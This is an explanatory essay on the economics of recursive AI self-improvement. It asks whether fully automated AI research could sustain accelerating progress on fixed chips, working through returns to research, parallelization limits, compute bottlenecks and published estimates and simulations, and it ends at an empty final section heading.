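# Whether automated research can sustain its own growth without automated chip and energy production

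## What it takes for research to feed its own growth

AI research is the work of finding better algorithms, training methods and data, and AI systems now do part of it. If they came to do all of it, better AI would produce more and better research, which would in turn produce better AI. Economists call this a feedback loop. But AI systems run on specialized chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and somebody has to build the chip factories, power plants and data centers. Even fully automated research could still have to wait for these to be built. Economists and forecasters disagree on whether automated research can nevertheless sustain its own growth, or whether chip and energy production must be automated too.

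### The claim that research is enough

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would need to invent nothing further.

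Good's argument assumes that a better design soon becomes a better machine, although somebody has to build it, and that each machine improves on its predecessor by enough to keep the sequence going. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence but deny that the explosion must follow, because useful ideas may become harder to find, or some input other than machine intelligence may limit the loop.

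Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes AI that can do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and it need not be a single system. PASTA could copy itself, run the copies at different speeds and set them to work on cheaper ways of making more PASTA. More ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. PASTA need not be smarter than people, because being as good as humans at making more PASTA systems could be enough for explosive progress. Karnofsky argues that today's computers do not start this loop because they cannot do everything innovation requires, and the number of human minds limits the rest.

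Karnofsky's description includes intellectual tasks like writing papers, designing experiments and designing manufacturing processes, but not running the factory. The economists Trammell and Korinek put more weight on automating production. In their review of growth models, fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, is enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would accelerate the change but "may not produce it in isolation".

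### Ideas and the people who find them

Both sides reason from a standard model of how research produces technology, which the economist Charles Jones set out in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI in this form:

> yearly addition to *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace of progress.

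The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, so percentage growth halves by the time the level of technology has doubled. *β* should be above zero because nobody can make the same discovery twice, and people tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

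Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found falling research productivity in every area they studied. They split growth into the number of researchers multiplied by what each contributes. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributed less than one eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

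This is less certain for a whole economy. The essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. The objection is weaker for a given line of chips or algorithms, though a new approach to AI could conceivably be the new product.

If ideas do get harder to find, steady progress needs ever more research effort. For most of history, progress itself supplied the extra effort, because better farming fed more people, who then had more ideas about farming. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists how long the human population took to double. The first doubling, from about 200 million people in the year 0, took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

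Then higher output began to make people richer without making them more numerous. An analysis from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy dates this change to around 1880, with the demographic transition, after which people had fewer children as output rose. (World population kept doubling for another century, so the date fits the richest countries better than the world as a whole.) In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky links this change to economic growth holding roughly steady over the last few hundred years instead of speeding up. He adds that economists still dispute how well the ideas-and-population story fits the historical record.

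An input is accumulable if people can get more of it by reinvesting what it helps produce. Machines are accumulable because a factory's output can pay for a second factory, but the human population today is not. A single company can hire more people, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. But these companies hire from a pool of people that AI progress does not enlarge, and even one doubling a year would multiply their staff a thousandfold in ten years.

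Karnofsky's thought experiment restores the link between output and population with a device that copies people at a price. In his example, 100 people make 100 units of output a year, every 10 units buy one copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 percent. In the second year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units. That buys 11.55 copies, so the population grows by 10.5 percent, up from 10 percent the year before. Karnofsky's spreadsheet eventually produced numbers too large to display. Another version, which also had new ideas but in which population grew at a constant rate regardless of output, ran for about a thousand years without this problem.

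### One million AI researchers

AI looks like the copying device made real. Duplicating a finished model costs next to nothing, but a copy does no work until it has a chip to run on. The computing capacity that AI chips supply, or compute, has three main uses here. Training compute goes into making a model, experimental compute into the test runs of research, and inference compute into running finished models. The supply of automated researchers depends on the last of these:

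> AI research labor = inference compute × work per unit of compute

The running example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A company has 100,000 chips for inference, and each chip runs AI systems that do the work of 10 human researchers. Together, the chips do the work of one million human researchers.

The company could reach two million in three ways. Better software could get the work of 20 researchers out of each chip. A new generation of chips could do twice the computing, so that 100,000 of them supply what 200,000 old ones would have. Or the company could install another 100,000 of the old chips. Better software needs only ideas, new chips need ideas and a factory to make them, and more old chips need factories and electricity but no new ideas. Tadepalli uses the same product but holds the number of chips fixed, and compares gains in efficiency to population growth among automated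 researchers.

Counting researchers this way hides differences in quality. Tadepalli objects that a plain head count implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. One million is therefore best read as an amount of useful work, and the multiplication does not show whether more copies can make up for missing ability.

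Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops that could raise the total. In the software loop, AI improves AI software, which yields more or better AI research labor on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as the simplest model of AI improving itself. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research and design for better chips, while people and existing factories still make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, power plants and data centers that add more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fourth, the economic loop, in which AI raises a country's output or an AI company's sales, which pays for more compute, which yields more AI.

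### Closed loops and strong loops

A feedback loop is closed if it drives the growth of every input that must grow for it to continue. In the old loop, new ideas increased the food supply, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop was closed until the demographic transition, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. The software loop, in which AI research improves AI, is closed if AI does all of the research and the research can continue without more chips. The economic loop, in which AI earns money to buy more chips, stays open as long as there are no additional chips to buy, however much AI earns.

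Whether a research loop is closed does not determine how fast it grows. Much of the confusion about "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI improving AI, comes from conflating closure with the speed of growth. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists the competing uses of the term in a research note. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, and others only to AI that improves itself without people. The loop already exists by the first definition, but we can infer very little from that about whether progress will speed up.

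Davidson and colleagues use a small example to show what it takes for growth to speed up. A system with 200 units of input makes 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of it. That adds 2 units, so its input grows by 1 percent. Once it has 400 units of input, it needs 4 new units to grow by 1 percent. If output has doubled to 40, a tenth of it supplies those 4 units and growth stays at 1 percent. If output has risen only to 30, the system still feeds its own growth, but the rate falls to 0.75 percent. Growth speeds up, to 1.25 percent, if output has risen to 50.

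The general measure is the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. In the software loop of the running example, the 100,000 chips are fixed, AI does all the research, and work per chip is the level of technology. One percent more work per chip gives 1 percent more AI research labor, an elasticity of 1. One percent more research labor speeds up discovery by *λ* percent, so the loop's strength is 1 × *λ*, or *λ*.

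Because the loop's strength is the product of its links, one weak link weakens the whole loop. If people still do much of the research, so that 1 percent more AI labor raises total research effort by only 0.3 percent, the strength drops to 0.3 × *λ*. If any link is zero, the strength is zero, and the link from output to population is now roughly zero.

Existing technology also affects the pace of discovery directly, with elasticity 1 − *β*. Cunningham and colleagues add this to the strength of the loop to get the total elasticity, here *λ* + 1 − *β*, which is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when technology is 1 percent better. The growth rate of technology falls if the total is below 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if it is exactly 1, and rises if it is above 1. In each row below, each chip starts out doing the work of 10 researchers, and that amount grows at first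 by 10 percent a year.

| *λ* | 1 − *β* | Total elasticity | Yearly growth at 10, 40 and 160 researchers per chip | Years from 10 to 40, then from 40 to 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 20, then 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 14, then 14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10%, 20%, 40% | 10, then 5 |

In the first row, progress never stops, but it doesn't accelerate. After 60 years the same chips do sixteen times the work they did at the start. The last row shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in inputs from outside the loop. Each fourfold rise takes half as long as the one before, so the next takes two and a half years, the one after that takes one and a quarter, and the equation reaches infinity 20 years after the start. This is hyperbolic growth, which in practice can last only until it meets some limit.

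Growth accelerates when *λ* + 1 − *β* exceeds 1, or equivalently when *λ*/*β* exceeds 1, a form that is easier to compare with data. This ratio is the return to research, *r*, which is the percentage by which a technology's level rises in the long run after a 1 percent increase in research effort. In the three rows *r* is 0.5, 1 and 2, and published estimates for software fall on both sides of 1. The effects of feedback loops also add up, so two loops that are each too weak to produce acceleration alone may produce it together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding condition for many sectors at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

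The table holds the elasticities constant, but they may change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and they show how this can produce a temporary acceleration. Suppose that two steps of training a model each take half the compute, and AI improves only the first. Even if that step eventually needs no compute, training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient, and the elasticity falls toward zero as training approaches that limit. An outside input that the loop needs but does not increase can have the same effect. Progress may therefore accelerate for a while even if the loop was never closed, and measurements from those years would not necessarily show that it wasn't.

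## More AI researchers on the same chips

AI researchers run on chips, so their number depends on both the supply of chips and how much work each chip does. The work done per chip has been rising quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, gives several measurements. By 2017, image-recognition systems needed one eighteenth of the computing power that equally good systems had needed in 2012. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Since late 2021, the cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved roughly every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of the drop. Forethought settles on an estimate that efficiency doubles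 every six months, both for training models and for running them.

At that rate, the company in the running example would go from the work of one million researchers to the work of four million in a year, still on 100,000 chips. But these gains came while AI companies were hiring more people and buying more chips every year, so it is unclear whether software would keep improving at this pace if AI did all the research and no more chips arrived.

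### The loop with hardware fixed

Let *K* be the number of chips and *S* the level of software, measured as the amount of research each chip can do. If AI does all the research, research effort is *K* × *S*, and the standard equation for technology becomes:

> yearly addition to *S* = *δ* × (*K* × *S*)^*λ* × *S*^(1−*β*)

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate:

> growth rate of *S* = *δ* × *K*^*λ* × *S*^(*λ*−*β*)

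Better software adds AI researchers but also uses up the easier improvements. Growth therefore accelerates only if the return to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, exceeds 1. The number of chips does not affect this condition. With *λ* at 0.6, doubling the chips would make progress about 52 percent faster at every level of software, but if progress was already slowing down, it would continue to do so.

If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If *β* is 0.857 instead, *r* is 0.7 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.84. These differences compound. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, a thousandfold improvement takes just under six years when *r* is 1.5 and about 25 years when *r* is 0.7, compared with ten years at a constant growth rate.

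### Estimating the return to research

Nobody can observe *r* for fully automated research, because AI has never done all of its own research. Economists estimate it from the years when people did the work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods. The simplest needs only two growth rates. If software improves at a steady pace while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

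Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of staff, which gives an *r* of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues count both compute and people as research effort. They assume effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so their *r* is 1.

Erdil and colleagues also develop statistical methods that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. One of their cases is Stockfish, an open-source chess program that developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Chess is a convenient case because researchers can calculate how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Stockfish's progress was also uneven, with a jump in efficiency in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

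The table also includes the values from a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and two estimates that Tadepalli reports from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Data | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | none |
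| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought, simulation | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, earlier report | Several fields of AI | none | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. The rows are not independent, because both Forethought reports draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

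The data are weak on both sides of the ratio. For research effort, it is often unclear whom to count. A study of chess programs could count only the people who work on the best ones, or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and a faster-growing input means a lower *r*. Leaving out an input can raise *r*. If larger experiments contributed to software progress but the estimate counts only staff, the staff will look more productive than they were. Outside AI, Bloom and colleagues dropped the falling price of light from their study because they could not add up all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

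Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. They report that often no available measure does.

Software progress is no easier to measure. Tadepalli combines four estimates of it, and the lowest is about a tenth of the others. That estimate comes from researchers who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on the scale of training. Taken alone, the 2.6-fold gain would put *r* near 0.1. Efficiency may also understate progress. Forethought points to techniques that make a finished model more useful, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, which most efficiency trends omit.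 One such technique is often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in a particular domain.

Even with a perfect estimate of *r*, we would not know how quickly progress speeds up, because that depends on *λ* minus *β* and the data give only the ratio *λ*/*β*. If *λ* were 0.3 and *β* 0.2, *r* would still be 1.5, but each doubling of software would raise the growth rate by only 7 percent instead of 15.

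### A simulation of full automation

Forethought's simulation starts on the day an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's research labor by 900. Forethought assumes that, from then on, compute stays constant and people cause no delays, such as pauses to check that the new systems are safe.

The first parameter is the immediate speed-up in software progress, which Forethought estimates at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The speed-up is far smaller than 900 because researchers duplicate work and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. The evidence for this estimate is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a total nearly three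 times as large as their overall estimates.

The second parameter is *r*, with the median of 1.2 from the table. The third is a ceiling on software efficiency, since a chip cannot do unlimited useful work. Forethought places the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, so software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient. About four of those orders of magnitude come from comparing AI training with the efficiency of human learning. The rest come from improvements beyond human learning, such as better data, and estimating these involves a fair amount of guesswork.

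The results depend heavily on the assumption that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, *r* drops to 1 after software has improved about 46-fold. Even if AI researchers never duplicated each other's work, progress at that point would be only about one and a half times as fast as at the start, and it would then slow down. With middle values, most of the burst therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and comparatively little from acceleration.

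Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. It put the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 percent, at least ten years into one year at about 20 percent, and three years into four months at about 40 percent. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, when better software and more compute contributed about equally. Because the simulation holds compute constant, three years of total progress requires six years of software progress at its recent rate.

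These figures are conditional on full automation and aren't forecasts of when or whether it will happen. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. The more robust finding is that a large burst of progress doesn't require extreme assumptions, but fitting thirty years of progress into one would require either 30 orders of magnitude of further gains or a new paradigm for building AI.

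### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Past models trained with three times as much compute scored about seven points higher. They assume that tripling training efficiency has the same effect.

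When *r* is 1, tripling efficiency requires tripling research effort. The loop can sustain itself only if the resulting seven-point gain is enough to triple research effort again, which works out to about 15 percent more research productivity per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would meet the threshold if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

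To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

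The comparison suggests that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over this period, and two flaws in the comparison strengthen that conclusion. First, staff self-reported the fourfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Second, the gain measures only help with people's work. Research effort also includes compute, so total effort must have risen by less than fourfold.

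The 9 percent figure also probably understates the current gain per point, because it is an average over more than a year and recent points have likely added more than early ones. The threshold also depends on *r*. If *r* is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the loop needs only about 8 percent per point, so 9 would be enough. With the chess value of 0.83, it needs nearly 19. The calibration is useful for tracking the loop, but *r* is uncertain enough to change the conclusion.

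### Too many researchers at once

The exponent *λ* already allows for duplicated work. With *λ* at 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast. But the equation applies the same discount at any workforce size, so it implies that a company with enough researchers could make progress at any speed.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process with what they have learned. In AI research, many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers also have to fit their results together and avoid repeating each other's work.

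Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at one time. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", his term for the tools for dividing up work and recombining it. Suppose the company in the running example goes from one million AI researchers to ten million, but its tools can coordinate only two million. The other eight million contribute nothing, so progress becomes 1.5 times as fast instead of four times as fast.

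The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on *r* still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 would still be necessary for an explosion, but no longer sufficient.

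Trammell gives several good replies to this. AI systems can start work with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the limit a great deal, though probably only once. Each AI researcher may also become more intelligent, which speeds up research without adding more researchers. Copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, but developers may learn to make them more diverse than any human team.

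Historical data can't settle the matter, because every estimate of *λ* comes from groups of far fewer than a million researchers. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents stop helping. Until somebody runs such experiments, estimates of *r* above 1 are weaker evidence for an explosion than they appear.

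### Research tasks that AI cannot do

The software equation assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so doing one very well cannot make up for neglecting another.

The tasks that only people can do eventually limit the growth that efficiency gains alone can produce. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor would raise research output only about sixfold, with people concentrating on the other half. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold. Capability gains alone are not enough either, because they spread the same amount of AI labor, one million AI researchers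 for the company in the running example, over more tasks.

Acceleration can last only if each kind of progress has a return to research above 1. The return for efficiency is the *r* of 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that AI completes successfully 50 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the contribution of more compute to this trend, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability.

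If these estimates are right, tasks that AI can't yet do are not the main obstacle. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poor to support such an estimate. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress.

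In this model, acceleration can continue without research ever becoming fully automated, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

The capability estimate is less reliable than its size suggests. METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the calculation has to extend the pattern to research projects that last months. The calculation also assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist just an afternoon, but the choice is much harder to check than a computer program.

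Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way the loop could fall short. AI could become rapidly better at the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, such as optimizing code against a clear measure of success, without becoming much better at most other work. The software loop would then accelerate with little effect on the broader economy.

### Which equations explode

In the standard equation, if the growth rate keeps rising, the technology level *S* reaches infinity at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, which makes progress depend on a fixed power of *S*. If each AI researcher's contribution instead rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another, progress is proportional to *S* × log *S*. The growth rate then rises forever, so growth is faster than exponential, but *S*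 stays finite at every date.

In the equation, *S* reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the total time needed for all future improvements is finite. That total is the sum, from today's level of *S* to infinity, of each small gain in *S* divided by the speed of progress at that level. It is finite if the speed of progress is *S*^1.5 but infinite if the speed is *S* × log *S*.

Ord also makes a more practical point about how long each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In the standard equation, every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, but real improvements come in rounds, in which AI systems design a successor, train it and put it to work. Suppose each round doubles the software level. If rounds take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If they take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th round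 taking 12/*n* months, the software level still grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. If no round can take less than a month, growth eventually settles at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year.

Rounds probably can't become arbitrarily short, since training and testing a model always take some time. Ord therefore expects exponential growth at the speed of human research, then a period of acceleration, then exponential growth at the speed of machine research, and finally a plateau.

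Few modelers would object, because they expect the equation to fit only for a while, and a few years would be enough to transform AI. But Ord's analysis gives another reason why measuring progress over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion is under way. If monthly growth rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, it would be accelerating, but it would never lead to infinity, even if the pattern continued.

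### What fixed hardware permits

Automation can cause a burst of progress even if *r* is below 1. Suppose *r* is only 0.7, as in the second example at the start, and full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, the median in Forethought's simulation. If software used to double every six months, the first doubling now takes less than a month, and each later one takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. Progress slows from the first day, but unless software nears its ceiling, progress stays faster than before automation until software has improved about 3,000-fold. That takes a little over two years. At the old pace, software would have improved less than 30-fold in that time.

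The size of the burst therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If automation only doubles the pace, progress returns to its old speed after a 15-fold improvement. That improvement takes well over a year, compared with about two years at the old pace. There may be hardly any burst if the research tools can't coordinate the new workforce, if people still have to do essential tasks, or if experiments and training runs use up the available compute.

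Progress can keep accelerating after the initial speed-up only if *r* is above 1, and current estimates are too close to 1 to tell whether it is. Even with a high *r*, software on fixed hardware cannot improve forever. Forethought's ceiling is only 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress away at recent rates, and a strong loop would just reach it sooner. Fixed chips could therefore support a large burst of progress, perhaps an accelerating one, but growth beyond the ceiling would require better chips or more of them.

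## Experiments and training runs as limits on research

The software equation has only one input, the labor of AI researchers, but AI research also needs experiments. Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new training method will work, so they train models with it and compare the results, which takes compute. Suppose the company in the running example has another 100,000 chips for experiments. Better software lets it run ten million AI researchers instead of one million, but each experiment needs as much compute as before, so the ten million can run only as many experiments as the one million did. They can choose and design those experiments more carefully, but the gains from doing so may be limited.

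Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats compute bottlenecks as the best objection to the possibility of an accelerating software loop. The strength of the objection depends on how well research labor can substitute for compute.

### Labor and experiments in one equation

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. Let *L* be research labor, *E* experimental compute and *R* the research effort that enters the standard equation for technology. Then:

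> *R* = [*a* × *E*^*ρ* + (1−*a*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ*−1)/*σ*

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs will use about *σ* percent more compute per worker. When *σ* is 1, the function simplifies to *R* = *E*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*).

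Suppose the weights are equal and compute stays fixed at 1. If *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero as labor grows. This leaves only the compute term, and *R* cannot rise above 2^(−1/*ρ*). That limit is 2 when *σ* is 0.5 (*ρ* = −1) and 32 when *σ* is 0.83 (*ρ* = −0.2). There is no limit when *σ* is 1 or more.

| *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
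|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress accelerates in the software loop, which raises *L* but not *E*. If *σ* is above 1, progress accelerates when *r* exceeds 1, the usual condition. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* × (1−*a*) must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must be above 2. If *σ* is below 1, extra labor eventually adds almost nothing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find in this way, a fixed human staff could also produce an explosion, which they find implausible.

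Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate *a* from compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. Even in the middle case, where *σ* is 1, *r* would then have to exceed 3. Their central estimate of *r* for language models is 1.89, the highest in the previous section's table.

These conditions describe the long run, but a limit may not matter for some time. With *σ* at 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labor still makes research effort ten times as large.

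### Estimates from other industries

Because few people have tried to measure *σ* in AI research, the debate began with estimates from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. With equal weights, that would limit the gain from unlimited labor to about sixfold. The Epoch researchers concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought reports that economic estimates in general correspond to limits between about twofold and 100-fold, and argues that *σ* is probably higher in AI research than in these industries.

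Part of the argument is that estimates of *σ* are unreliable. Its effect is hard to separate from other influences, and the estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would change it by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but the true *σ* could as easily be lower as higher. The AI industry's history has a similar problem, because compute has grown faster than staff and companies have learned to use more compute per researcher. Automation would suddenly give them far more researchers per unit of compute, which none of them has experienced.

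The estimates also count workers without considering how smart or fast they are. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to imagine a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast. If they are right, and assumed no extra compute, *σ* must be above about 0.72, because with equal weights and a lower value, no amount of labor could produce a sixfold gain.

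Smarter researchers raise the limit only if they learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as a larger *E*. If a smarter researcher simply does the work of several others, that is a larger *L* and leaves the limit unchanged. Smarter researchers may well learn more from each experiment, but nobody has measured how much more.

Companies could also reorganize their research. Estimates of *σ* over longer periods tend to be higher, and Forethought cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that people gradually invent production methods suited to whatever input is abundant. AI researchers who think quickly might do this in days or weeks. At the theoretical extreme, they could replace experiments altogether by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads.

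That example does not work for AI systems on a fixed supply of chips, because their thinking also runs on chips. A language model that reasons through a multiplication uses far more compute than the multiplication itself. Reorganization in general is more plausible, but the company would have to find out which new methods work, and that might again require experiments.

Forethought also finds such low limits on the speed of software progress hard to believe. If *σ* were 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers using today's compute could not make progress much more than six times as fast. Yet they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimize every layer of the code and think of much better algorithms. Forethought considers any limit below 10 times the current speed implausible and doubts limits below 30. On the equal-weights assumption, a limit of at least 30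 puts *σ* between 0.83 and 1.

This judgment is informed by conversations with AI researchers, and others might judge differently. The five researchers whose opinions went into Forethought's simulation expected a 900-fold increase in labor to speed up progress by 2 to 20 times. With equal weights, a *σ* of 0.5 would give a speed-up of 2 and a *σ* of 0.83 would give 10, so their answers are compatible with both values. Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low limit.

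Finally, there may be several ways to improve AI, and a company needs only one that doesn't depend on large experiments. For example, it could build better tools around existing models, or have AI systems generate training data that makes the next systems better at generating data. In the production function, research stalls when one input stalls, which would be too pessimistic if researchers can switch methods. However, generating data also takes a lot of compute, and a method that needs little compute may run out of improvements early.

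Forethought concludes that compute probably won't hold back the early stages of a software explosion. It says that values of *σ* between 0.83 and 1 make little difference until labor has grown more than a thousandfold. The table suggests a somewhat larger difference, since research effort at a thousandfold is already three times as high with a *σ* of 1 as with 0.83. Forethought's tentative probability of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, is 10 to 40 percent. (Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.)

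### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

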